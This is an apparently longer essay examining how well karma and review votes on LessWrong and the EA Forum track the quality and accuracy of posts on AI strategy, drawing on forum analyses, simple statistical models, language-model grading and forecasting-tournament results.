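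LessWrong added agreement votes to comments in 2022, and the EA Forum soon followed. Readers can now cast one vote on whether they agree with a comment and another on whether others should see it. Only the second vote changes the karma of the comment and its author. The separate votes were meant to let people reward a useful comment they think is mistaken. LessWrong did not add agreement votes to posts, so an essay's score there doesn't separate the two judgments.

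The two votes are still correlated. At the end of 2022, an EA Forum user plotted karma against agreement for that year's comments and found a strong relationship with a few outliers, but did not report a correlation coefficient. A commenter noticed that the comments with the most agreement all defended the movement, mostly its leaders, against criticism. A LessWrong user made the same general observation about that site.

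Karma and agreement scores may rise together because people upvote whatever they agree with, despite the instructions, or because good comments win people over. Another explanation, which a commenter on the 2022 analysis thought the most important, is that some comments have more readers. For example, 70 percent of voters might upvote each of two comments and 60 percent might agree with each, with the rest voting the other way and every vote worth one point. A comment with 10 voters would then get 4 karma and 2 agreement, and one with 100 voters would get 40 and 20, although readers think equally well of both. Dividing each score by the number of votes would remove much of this effect, but the 2022 plot doesn't appear to use scores adjusted this way.

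The LessWrong user suggested making the exceptions easier to find. If many readers disagree with a comment but still give it high karma, they probably found something in its argument that they hadn't considered. Such a comment may be more useful to a reader judging AI strategy than one with high karma and high agreement.

### The Annual Review

LessWrong holds a second vote on older posts each year, called the Annual Review. Users vote on posts from the year before last or, towards the end of the year, from the previous year, so that each post has had about a year to age. The Review is meant to show whether posts that excited people at the time still make sense later. A member of the team justified it by writing that most of the site's subjects don't allow quick experiments with decisive results, and that even where experiments are easy, as in machine learning, it isn't clear how much they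 reveal about whether AI will kill everyone.

The annual review has three stages. In the first, users give positive or negative votes to posts they remember from the year. Each voter has 500 points, and a vote can have a strength of 1, 4 or 9. A vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 points, so the three strengths use 1, 10 and 45 points. A voter could give eleven posts a 9, or fifty posts a 4. Each extra unit of strength uses more points than the one before, which discourages people from giving a 9 to everything they liked.

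Posts with at least two positive votes go on to a month of discussion, when anyone can write a review. The organisers ask for information that would help voters, such as how someone used the idea or what misunderstanding it caused. In the final stage, users vote on posts that have at least one review, and the site makes them skim the reviews first. LessWrong then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote weight, so a 9 counts for 90 from someone with 25,000 karma and 27 from someone with 100. The moderators treat the result as a strong guide to the year's best posts but reserve some editorial judgment.

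The round for 2024 went as follows:

| Stage | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% |
| Chosen for the year's best | 50 | 1.0% |

Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, but only 135 of the voters cast six or more votes. Joe Carlsmith took first place and had six of the 50 posts.

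The Review improves on ordinary voting because voters have had time to see whether an idea proved useful, must ration their votes, and see at least some criticism before deciding. A critical review that earns enough karma also appears beside the post when the site later features it. This happened to one of the previous round's leading posts, which was about AI control (the attempt to use AI systems safely even if they turn out to be untrustworthy). But the voters come from the same community, and karma still weights their votes. A year is also seldom long enough to test whether a company's strategy reduces the risk of catastrophe, though it is long enough to test a forecast about next year's models.

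One user complained that the Review doesn't try to prove anything wrong, and proposed an "anti-review" of posts that were popular at the time and turned out to be false or badly confused. A reply suggested that readers could get such a list by comparing the original scores with the Review's results. That comparison would pick up many posts that were merely topical or forgotten, because the 4,155 posts nobody nominated in the 2024 round include both good and bad ones. Another user pointed out that, since a post needs a review to reach the final vote, a critic who reviews a bad post may help it get there.

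### The dispute over weighted votes

Many users object to giving some people's votes several times the weight of others'. In 2022 one of them argued on the EA Forum that the most active users are usually the most committed to the movement, and so the most likely to share its assumptions, and that heavier votes magnify an influence they would have anyway. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, described a feedback loop in which popular views earn more karma, which gives their holders stronger votes that they can use to raise similar views and hide dissent. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, on LessWrong, makes a related complaint about status, arguing that it distorts people's picture of the truth in ways they find hard to correct.

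A commenter on the 2025 poll showed how a minority can hide a post. In his example, three people cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and nine people cast ordinary upvotes worth 2 each. The score is −6, although three quarters of the voters approved. He proposed that when the site decides what to hide, at most a third of the votes on each side should count as strong. The downvotes would then total 13 points against 18 for the upvotes, and the post would stay visible.

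Strong votes also favour people who express themselves forcefully. *Eliminate or Adjust Strong Upvotes to Improve the Forum* compares voting to conversation at a party, where some guests state every opinion firmly and others, often including its author, hold the same opinion just as firmly but put it more tentatively. If the first group casts strong votes more freely, the score will reflect temperament as well as judgment. This is the confidence heuristic again, except that the extra weight comes from how the software counts strong votes, even if a confident tone misleads no reader.

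Defenders reply that vote weight rewards judgment that other users have tested over many posts. A user can cast a 9-point vote only after their writing has earned 10,000 points, which takes most people years. One defender thought experienced users could rescue good posts that "don't look fancy to newcomers", so weighting would counteract the use of polish as a stand-in for correct analysis. Others said that weighted votes make moderation manageable, keep out fake accounts, and stop crowds of new visitors from deciding the score whenever a subject becomes popular. Several people who answered Howard's poll found the forum's discussions unusually good and thought that well-argued posts with unpopular views still did well.

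Most people who explained their poll answers supported some weighting, though several wanted a lower maximum. But as one opponent noted, people the system drives away don't answer polls on the forum. He said that after he argued against claims about race and intelligence, someone downvoted his older posts, which reduced his voting power. The EA Forum forbids such mass downvoting, and its administrators can look up who voted if they suspect it, but they can't easily detect a handful of spiteful votes.

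The feedback loop is probably weaker than its critics fear, at least among established users, because voting power grows much more slowly than karma. Someone with ten times another user's karma may have a strong vote only one and a half times as heavy. The top users also disagree with one another. One respondent pointed out that the account with the second-highest karma on the EA Forum belonged to a prominent critic of the movement's largest funder. The imbalance is much greater for newcomers, including those with real expertise. An economist or former official who has never posted before starts with a vote worth 1.

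Writers gain karma when other users like their posts. One supporter compared the system to a market, in which influence goes to people with a good track record, but a market pays traders when events turn out as they bet. An author could earn 10,000 karma from essays about AI that all later prove wrong, and would keep all of it unless readers returned to change their votes. Karma also isn't specific to a subject, so someone who earned it by writing about malaria can cast a 9-point vote on a post about when AI will match human experts.

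## What karma scores agree with

Karma could still be a fair guide to quality if the posts that readers like are usually good. Several forum users have checked this by comparing posts' karma with another rating of the same posts, and found correlations of about 0.36 to 0.47. The other rating was nearly always a later opinion from the same community, so the comparisons don't test whether the posts were right.

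### LessWrong's first Annual Review

LessWrong's first Annual Review covered posts from 2018. According to *2018 Review*, 59 of the 430 eligible voters took part, and they judged 75 posts. In a reply to *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, one user reported a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its total in the Review vote. With so few posts, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.14 to 0.54.

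One post, *Affordance Widths*, lowered this figure considerably. Voters gave it a total of −140, and a member of the team thought this was probably because they didn't want its author in a book of the site's best writing, rather than because of the post's merits. Without that post, the correlation rises to 0.425. The correlation between karma and a post's place in the final ranking was higher, at 0.46 in absolute value, probably because a ranking limits the effect of extreme totals.

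The same team member worried that the vote had felt more like "ranking posts by prestige" than ranking them by truth or usefulness. If so, karma and the Review might agree partly because both reward admired authors. A single voter could also change a post's total substantially. One voter spent 465 of their 500 points on a vote of −30 against one post, and a commenter estimated that each post had only 10 to 20 voters.

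The sample could make the correlation look too low. Users nominated posts they remembered and valued, so the sample of 75 leaves out most of the year's low-scoring posts. A correlation usually shrinks when the sample covers only part of the range. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professional players. If karma were 1.5 times as spread out among all posts from 2018 as among the nominated ones, the standard correction would raise the correlation from 0.355 to about 0.49.

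Exposure could inflate the correlation. People mostly voted on posts they had read, and the site shows high-karma posts to more readers for longer. An excellent post with little karma could get few votes in the Review because hardly anyone had seen it.

The organisers hoped the Review would correct a bias in karma. In *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review*, one of them wrote that upvotes disproportionately reward posts for being exciting, and comments reward them for being controversial. If the Review did correct this, some of the disagreement between karma and Review scores reflects that bias and not just noise. But the organisers had no independent measure of quality to check whether it worked.

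LessWrong has since started using karma to forecast the Review. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* describes a bot that opens a market on Manifold, a prediction site, whenever a post reaches 100 karma. Traders bet on whether the post will make the Review's top fifty. The market opens at 14 percent, and the title implies that this is too high, since a bet against the post costs 86 cents for each dollar it can win. Even half that chance would be well above the 1 percent of all 2024 posts that made the final fifty. But posts with at least 100 karma are the Review's default candidates, so karma helps decide the result it is supposed to predict.

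### Two comparisons on the EA Forum

The EA Forum held a similar vote, the Decade Review. According to *Results from the First Decade Review*, users chose the posts from effective altruism's first decade that they had found most useful and important. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young looked for the review's top 150 posts in a list of the 371 posts with the most karma after adjusting for the forum's growth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47.

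That correlation depends on an arbitrary choice. More than half of the Decade Review posts were not on the karma list, and Young assigned each missing post a karma rank of 1,000. Their real ranks could have been anything from 372 down, and a different assigned rank would have changed the correlation. The missing posts are more informative than the correlation, because someone who had read all 371 posts on the karma list would have missed more than half of the posts that voters later valued most. Young called the analysis "mediocre" but thought the karma system had earned a passing grade.

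Karma is also hard to compare across years. A user quoted in *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* recalled that before late 2018 every vote was worth one point, and that the forum never re-weighted old votes when it introduced strong votes. The adjustment for growth may not remove this difference.

The other EA Forum comparison used one person's estimates instead of a vote. In *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, Sempere (2021) estimated the value of ten prize-winning posts from 2017 and 2018. He measured value in units of roughly one particularly good research paper, and his ranges spanned several orders of magnitude. He advised readers not to take the figures too seriously.

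*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* (Grilo, 2022) compares karma with the midpoint of Sempere's range for eight of the posts. The correlation was between 0.42 and 0.45, depending on whether Grilo used karma itself, its logarithm, its square root or its square. With eight posts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and these had p-values of around 0.3. Midpoints are also a poor summary of very wide ranges, because they depend almost entirely on the upper end. The midpoint between 0.001 and 0.1 is about 0.05, and it would barely move if the lower end were ten times smaller.

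Grilo also used the best-fitting model to predict karma from value. It predicted about 67 points for both a thoughtful comment and a good blog post, although the blog post was ten times as valuable. Grilo called these predictions "quite poor". This sample also covers a narrow range, because all the posts had won prizes.

| Karma compared with | Posts | Correlation | Rough 95% interval | Main weakness |
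|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote total in LessWrong's Review of 2018 | 75 | 0.355 | 0.14 to 0.54 | Only nominated posts, few voters |
| Rank in the EA Forum's Decade Review | 150 | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.59 | Over half the karma ranks are invented |
| Sempere's estimates of value | 8 | 0.43 | −0.39 to 0.87 | Tiny sample, one person's guesses |

The intervals account only for chance differences between posts, not for the weaknesses in the last column, so the Decade Review's interval looks more precise than it is.

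### What a correlation of 0.36 buys

Suppose a reader with little time reads only the top 5 percent of posts by karma. How much better are those posts than average? Assume that karma and quality both follow a bell curve, measure each in standard deviations from its own average, and call their correlation r. Then:

quality = r · karma + √(1 − r²) · everything else

Here "everything else" has an average of zero and is unrelated to karma. The top 5 percent of a bell curve averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the average quality of the chosen posts is 2.06 times r.

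| Correlation | Average quality of the top 5% by karma | Share of those posts that are below average in quality | Chance that the higher-karma post of a random pair is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 0.74 | 22% | 62% |
| 0.47 | 0.97 | 14% | 66% |
| 1.00 | 2.06 | 0% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.36, a reader who picks from the top 5 percent of posts by karma does much better than one who picks at random, since the average post in that group is better than about 77 percent of all posts. But karma is a poor way to choose between two particular essays, because the one with more karma is better only 62 percent of the time. Most of the best work would also be outside the top karma group, which would contain only about 17 percent of the best 5 percent of posts.

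These figures are approximate because real karma is more lopsided than a bell curve. They also treat the Review vote as if it were quality. If Review votes correlated with being right at only 0.5, and karma were connected to being right only through the Review voters' opinions, karma would correlate with being right at 0.18, and the top posts would be only 0.37 standard deviations more correct than average. But a vote by so few people is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation, so karma might agree better with a more careful version of the same judgment.

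### Subject, length and audience

Staff at the EA Forum found that all ten of the highest-karma posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community, though such posts received less than a third of all karma that year. They attributed this to the number of people who vote: few readers feel qualified to judge a specialised post, while nearly everyone has an opinion about the community. They gave the hypothetical example of an author who writes about a problem with randomised trials and gets a few appreciative questions, then writes a quick post about the forum's font and gets far more karma.

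One reader defended this arrangement, saying that high karma is a useful sign that a post is interesting and accessible to a general reader. She thought few high-karma posts were poor, though many good posts went unnoticed. Another user tested whether few high-karma posts were poor by sampling 20 at random and looking for significant problems in their reasoning. He guessed that about 30 percent of high-karma posts had such problems, with a 90 percent interval from 10 to 50 percent. But he didn't sample low-karma posts, so the exercise can't show whether karma is linked to good reasoning. Karma would be quite informative if 60 percent of low-karma posts had such problems, but useless for this purpose if 30 percent did.

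The same user found that the average EA Forum post was 1,235 words, while posts with at least 125 karma averaged 2,600. Longer posts may contain more evidence, and the better forecasters in the tournaments described earlier also wrote more. But established authors may write longer posts and have more followers. He thought the link between length and quality was probably too weak to draw any conclusions from.

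Posts that appear on both LessWrong and the EA Forum are a better test of the audience's influence, since only the readers differ. One user sorted 189 such posts into six categories and modelled how the LessWrong score rose with the EA Forum score in each category.

| Category | Posts | LessWrong karma for each 100 points on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
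| AI safety, hypothetical scenarios | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety, factual | 32 | 81 |
| Doing the most good | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes | 11 | 35 |

A post about a hypothetical AI scenario gained nearly twice as much karma on LessWrong, relative to its EA Forum score, as a factual post about AI safety did. The model doesn't show which audience judges better. LessWrong's readers may overvalue speculation, or the EA Forum's readers may undervalue it. Either way, one of the two scores is a worse measure of quality than it looks, and a reader who uses karma to compare an imagined scenario with a factual report is partly measuring the site's tastes. The exact figures are unreliable because the categories were one person's judgment, authors chose which posts to share on both sites, and the model forces a post with no karma on one site to have none on the other.

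Karma may also depend on how the first readers respond. In the 2018 data, a LessWrong user saw that karma tracked Review votes fairly steadily up to about 150 karma and much more loosely above that. The user suspected an information cascade, in which people upvote a post because it already has many upvotes. The looser link could also have arisen because LessWrong made every user vote at full strength until June 2018.

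In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern tested a related effect in 2012 with the help of other authors. After one of them published a post, a coin toss decided whether an account Gwern had created would comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", with a stock reason such as "not very interesting". A month later, the eight posts with a favourable comment averaged 44 karma and the nine with an unfavourable one averaged about 21. Without one very popular post, the favourable group averaged 33. A test that doesn't assume a bell curve gave p-values of 0.11 with that post and 0.20 without it, so the whole difference could be chance.

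Gwern also quotes the abstract of a much larger randomised experiment on a social news site. Positive social influence made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average, but users tended to correct negative influence. If LessWrong and the EA Forum work the same way, two equally good posts can get quite different scores because of who voted first.

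### Grades from language models

Language models can grade thousands of posts, more than any panel of experts has time for. In a 2025 project with Matt Brooks and Rob Gordon, Alejandro Botas had models grade every fourth EA Forum post, in date order, since the start of 2024. For each post, the model received the text, a set of criteria and some context from earlier posts, and gave a score from 1 to 10. The criteria included the quality of the reasoning and evidence, and overall "epistemic quality", meaning roughly how well the post helps readers form accurate beliefs.

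The grades for epistemic quality correlated with karma, and the correlation was higher for more capable models. More detailed instructions also raised it, even with the same model. Botas concluded that the grades track real quality to some extent, and that graders that agree more with karma are probably better. The result was similar for posts from before and after the models' training data ended, so it is unlikely that the models had simply memorised the scores.

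One commenter objected that the grades might be measuring the tone or complexity of the language, which could also correlate with karma. Another noticed that a news update with job listings had received a particularly high grade. Botas accepted that the grades partly measure things other than quality, but pointed out that they do change with the question the models are given. Grades for quality correlated more with karma, and grades for controversy more with the number of comments. This shows that the models distinguish a controversial post from a good one, but not that they distinguish a good post from one that only sounds good.

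The objection is serious because two bad measures can agree with each other. Suppose karma and a model's grades each correlate with polish at 0.6, polish has nothing to do with being right, and karma and the grades have nothing else in common. Karma and the grades will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, even though neither contains any information about the truth. That is about as strong as the correlation between karma and LessWrong's Review votes. More capable models could agree better with karma because they are better at recognising what forum readers like.

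The commenter proposed asking the models to grade posts on simpler qualities, such as how articulate or well structured they are. If those grades predicted karma as well as the grades for reasoning did, tone would be the simpler explanation. Planting errors in polished and unpolished posts, as in the experiment proposed earlier for economics papers, would be a stronger test because the researcher would know which posts were flawed.

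Rob Gordon has already used the results to build a tool that gives writers on these forums five AI reviewers, based on qualities that correlated with karma, such as cooperativeness and use of evidence. The tool should help people write better posts if the correlations reflect sound reasoning, but if they reflect tone, it will help people sound right, and karma will become a worse guide to correct analysis as more writers use it.

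### Opinions checked against opinions

Shared taste could also explain much of the agreement between karma and the reviews. The organisers of LessWrong's first Review planned to give the vote to users with at least 1,000 karma, which they had earned by writing what other users liked. Many of these voters had presumably upvoted the same posts a year or two earlier. Hindsight may have changed their minds, but it couldn't help much with questions that were still open.

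Forum software sometimes pushes later judgments of a post towards its karma score. At the end of 2023 the EA Forum asked users to mark the year's most valuable posts, on a page that sorted posts first by the user's own vote and then by karma. The staff acknowledged that this probably gave high-karma posts more marks. To find underrated posts, they divided the number of marks by karma raised to the power of 1.5, an exponent they chose because it gave a sensible-looking list. By that formula, a post with 50 karma and 3 marks ranks above one with 200 karma and 10 marks.

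The community's priorities affect both scores too. In a reply to Grilo, Evan Gaensbauer pointed out that for people who care most about the suffering of invertebrates, a minority even among effective altruists, the posts they value most may have below-average karma. Similarly, if an unpopular view about Anthropic's lead turned out to be right, the posts defending it could still have both low karma and low Review votes, and the two scores would agree.

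Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the karma of posts that made forecasts and the accuracy of those forecasts, which would be the most useful comparison for readers of AI strategy. An early LessWrong survey comes closer, though it concerns users rather than posts. People answered ten questions with known answers and estimated how likely each of their answers was to be right. Respondents overall were somewhat overconfident. Those with at least 1,000 karma were less so, and they were almost perfectly calibrated when one question about a video game was excluded. This is modest evidence that high-karma users know how much they know. It doesn't show that they know more, and judging one's memory for facts is different from forecasting AI.

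Karma was also loosely related to education. According to *No apparent Dunning Kruger effect for LW participation*, early survey respondents with a PhD reported a median karma of 100, compared with 8 for those with a master's degree and 0 for those with a bachelor's. Nearly half of those who reported a score put zero, many presumably because they had no account, so the differences may reflect who took part more than whose writing readers preferred.

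### When the right answers are known

In some other fields, votes can be compared with right answers. On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions about code and vote on the answers. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, classed 1,429 answers containing security-related code as secure (785) or insecure (644). The insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for the secure ones.

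The insecure answers also had nearly twice as many views, about 36,500 on average against 18,700, so part of the gap comes from exposure. But dividing average scores by average views still puts them ahead, at about 0.38 points per thousand views against 0.27. A likely reason is that programmers vote on what they can check. They can see immediately whether code runs, but most can't see whether an attacker could exploit it. Readers of AI strategy can similarly tell whether an essay is clear and interesting, but not whether its advice would work.

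An author's reputation was a slightly better guide than the score. Of the answers by highly reputable users, 34 percent were insecure, compared with 45 percent of all answers in the study. Chen and colleagues concluded that reputation fails to identify trustworthy users on security questions. The one-in-three failure rate supports that conclusion, but the difference suggests that reputation is somewhat informative.

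Highly cited papers gain attention much as high-karma posts do. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, used results from large projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and general science. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had more citations than papers whose findings held up, and the gap didn't shrink after the failures became public. Only 12 percent of the later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since the second experiment can also go wrong, but replication tests accuracy much more directly than votes do.

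Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to more interesting results. They also cite evidence that experts are good at predicting which papers will replicate. So researchers could often identify shaky findings when asked to, but their citations didn't reflect this. The same could be true of forum voters. LessWrong asks them what they want to see more of, and their answers might be more accurate if they were asked how likely a post's main claim is to be true.

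## The argument that votes reward persuasion over accuracy, premise by premise

Some users think that voting on these forums does something worse than measure quality badly. One LessWrong post complains that upvotes turn the site into "an elaborate popularity contest", in which posts that suit the majority rise and unpopular ones languish. Applied to AI strategy, the complaint becomes an argument with four premises:

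1. Most voters can't check a claim about AI strategy when they vote on it.
2. They therefore vote on what they can see, which is the prose, the tone, the author's name and whether they agree.
3. On this subject, those features are only weakly tied to accuracy.
4. Votes decide what people read, and authors adapt to what earns votes.

The conclusion that the forums select for persuasion over accuracy depends on all four premises. If voters could check the claims, for example, it would hardly matter that confident prose is easy to produce.

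### Can voters check what they vote on?

Many people who vote on posts about AI work on it for a living and can catch mistakes that a hobbyist would miss. How much this helps depends on the claim. An essay arguing that Anthropic's lead makes AI safer might cite a company's policy, calculate a probability and predict how rivals will behave. A specialist can check the citation in minutes and the calculation in an hour, but nobody can check the prediction before voting.

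Voters also have little time. One LessWrong commenter contrasted them with judges, who have training, rules and hours or days to decide, and must still step aside when they have an interest in the case. Forum users often vote within minutes, tired after work, on subjects where many of them have taken a side.

Comments make up for some of this, because one reader who checks a claim can save others the trouble. In LessWrong's Annual Review of posts from 2023, one reviewer cast the strongest negative vote allowed against a post because it too often misdescribed the views of people it quoted. Another calculated that the shares recommended in a post about investing in AI had since returned about 60 percent a year. A third reread a post about companies' voluntary safety policies and found it mostly reasonable, but thought it should have said that companies were unlikely to pause on their own until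 they had reached a reasonable level of safety. Anthropic has since declined to commit to pausing alone, which fits that reviewer's doubt.

These reviews appeared at least a year after the posts, so they presumably came too late to inform most of the original votes.

Scores are a poor substitute for comments. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem whose right answer seems wrong at first. The right answer spread when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. A karma score is more like showing answers without arguments, since readers can see from it what others concluded but not why.

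The first premise is therefore true of most strategic conclusions but not of all the facts and reasoning behind them. Active commenters on a forum can catch many errors in an essay and still be unable to tell whether its advice is right.

### Good reasons and other things that win people over

Voters who can't check a conclusion could still judge the reasons for it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, found that people can be very good at this. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the students had to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

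After each puzzle, the student read a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no indication of that person's confidence. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of 35 cases after reading an argument for a wrong one.

In a larger online experiment with a logic puzzle, 65 of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer changed their minds after reading one good argument. Those who had been surest were about as likely to change as the rest. Trouche and colleagues then altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked. If people had been responding to how the argument sounded, it should still have persuaded them, but it persuaded only one of the 26 people who had the right answer.

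The result also held in conversation. In 11 groups of Swiss students, at least one member had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 groups reached the right answer, including four in which somebody else had been more confident.

These experiments count against the idea that people can only vote on appearances. But Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems with provable answers, which give good arguments their best chance of persuading people. Even among these, confidence mattered much more on one arithmetic puzzle they gave to ten-year-olds. They also cite an earlier study in which pairs solved easy maths problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 cases, and in seven of those the pair adopted the wrong answer. They note that people throughout history have defended wrong theories in physics with very good reasons, because the concepts needed to see the mistake did not exist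 yet. AI strategy is probably more like early physics than like the bat-and-ball problem.

In the adviser experiments, people who got no feedback moved further towards the advice of those who sounded sure, but the advisers gave no reasons. A strategy essay gives many reasons, and an attentive reader can follow most of them. Voters probably respond to the reasons where they can judge them and to other features where they can't. Nobody has measured how much each affects votes on these forums.

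One LessWrong author spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which got 71 and 36 karma, then wrote three posts in a few hours each, which got 57, 60 and 121. The author thought a month of work fills a post with dull technical detail, while a few hours produce stories, rants and speculation, which are more fun to read. The author advised anyone who wanted karma to choose a clickbait title and a currently disputed subject, make the post easy to read, and support beliefs already popular on the site, adding that a thorough literature review would lower the score.

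Others remember it differently. The author was answering someone who thought it virtually impossible to score highly on LessWrong without writing at length. In an older discussion, another user said that obvious points, silly jokes and well-phrased restatements of familiar ideas earned about as much karma as moderately thoughtful comments, though excellent insights "shoot through the roof". These accounts are anecdotal. The author's five posts differed in subject as well as effort, and people remember the scores that surprised them. The accounts agree that entertaining readers earns karma, and the older one suggests that outstanding work does too.

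### Two causes of a high score

If voters respond partly to how a post reads, the harm depends on how closely good writing is tied to being right, and critics and defenders of the forums disagree about this. Defenders can say that people who think clearly tend to write clearly, so a vote for good prose is indirectly a vote for good thinking.

A simple model shows how much the answer matters. In it, votes depend on accuracy and on polish, meaning everything that makes a post appealing without making it more correct. The model assumes that votes correlate at 0.3 with accuracy and 0.6 with polish, and that accuracy and polish are independent. These inputs are invented. The measured correlations are between karma and readers' opinions, so they can't supply either number.

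With every quantity measured in standard deviations from its average, and following a bell curve, the model is:

votes = 0.3 · accuracy + 0.6 · polish + 0.74 · everything else

The top 5 percent of posts by votes average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in votes, 0.62 (0.3 × 2.06) in accuracy and 1.24 (0.6 × 2.06) in polish.

In this model, voting selects twice as strongly for polish as for accuracy, so a critic can be right that the forums favour persuasion. The average top post is still more accurate than about 73 percent of all posts.

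The model also has a less obvious consequence. Among posts with the same number of votes, the correlation between accuracy and polish is:

(0 − 0.3 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = −0.24

Polish and accuracy were independent across all posts, but they are negatively correlated among posts with equal votes. A clumsy essay with 100 karma must have earned its votes some other way, possibly through accuracy, while an elegant one may owe them to its elegance. If one of two posts with equal scores is a full standard deviation more polished than the other, its expected accuracy under the model is 0.28 standard deviations lower. A reader who believed the inputs should therefore choose the less polished post.

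This advice assumes that accuracy and polish are independent. If they instead correlate at 0.3, because clear thinkers write better, and the other two numbers stay the same, the top posts are exactly as accurate as before. But among posts with equal votes, the correlation between accuracy and polish becomes +0.16, so the reader should choose the more polished one. This correlation turns positive once the correlation across all posts passes 0.18.

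Nobody knows whether the figure for AI strategy is above or below 0.18. In forecasting tournaments, some features of good reasoning, such as weighing competing views, correlated with accuracy at up to about 0.3, but those features are not the same as polish. Language models have probably weakened any link between polish and accuracy.

### What votes do to readers and authors

Votes strongly affect what people read, though moderators and recommendation software also choose which posts to show. The best reply to the critics is that karma is meant to mark what is worth reading rather than what is true, so a weak link between votes and accuracy doesn't mean karma is failing.

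This defends the voters well, but it doesn't help a reader who takes a high score as a sign that an essay is right. One LessWrong user proposed adding agreement votes to posts as well as comments to reduce the confusion. The defence also depends on a post's value to readers being separate from its accuracy. The two are hard to separate in an essay that tells people which AI company to work for, because readers may act on it.

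Whether authors adapt is a separate question. The author who gave the recipe for karma doesn't follow it. They called karma "meaningless internet points", took pride in several posts with very low scores, and preferred to judge a post by whether their former self would have learned a lot from it. A reader replied that karma affects how many people see a post, which most authors do care about.

Voting could shape the forums even if no author changed how they write. Writers who get little attention may leave, and newcomers may copy the posts they see at the top. These effects can make the forums better or worse. In the older discussion, one user guessed that people who posted poor comments had been voted down and had left, which would have improved the site.

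In the two-cause model, an extra standard deviation of accuracy adds 0.3 standard deviations of votes, and an extra standard deviation of polish adds 0.6. An author who does care about votes and finds both equally hard to improve will therefore gain twice as many votes by working on polish, and a language model makes polish much easier to improve than accuracy.

If every author followed this incentive until all posts were equally polished, polish would no longer affect the ranking, and the correlation between votes and accuracy would rise from 0.3 to 0.3 / √(1 − 0.6²), or about 0.38. The effort put into polish would be wasted, but votes would be a slightly better guide to accuracy. Polish distorts the ranking most when some authors' posts are much more polished than others'.

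### A tournament that paid people to persuade

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Superforecasters are people with excellent records on short-range political questions. Participants worked alone at first, then in separate expert and superforecaster teams, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts.

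Nobody can pay a forecaster for correctly predicting human extinction, so the tournament's organisers rewarded other things. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes, according to Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that there were also rewards for forecasting nearer events correctly and for guessing what other participants would say. The prizes for explanations made the tournament something like a forum that pays users for the votes their posts receive.

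The table shows the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| | First forecast, in private | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' estimate divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap in percentage points halved, almost entirely because the experts became less worried. Karger doesn't put much weight on this, because the change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, and news during the tournament could have caused it. Even at the end, the experts' estimate was about eight times as high as the other group's. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They found this easier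 to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when the risk of an embarrassing result is far off.

The format may also have made persuasion harder. The two groups had been working for months by the time they met, and some participants said their motivation had faded. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, wrote that the persuasion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He was more worried about AI than most of the others, and his main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work on the mathematics of cause and effect, and the other person came to think the problem might be solvable.

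Citing famous people did little good. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the discussion made no progress.

If eloquence or confidence easily changed minds about AI risk, people paid to be persuasive in the tournament should have changed more of them. But the tournament's readers were unusually careful and had committed to their own forecasts, so a forum reader who is skimming might be easier to persuade. The tournament does suggest that a post can win votes without changing readers' minds. Agreement may therefore matter most among the visible features in the second premise, with people upvoting essays that argue well for what they already believe.

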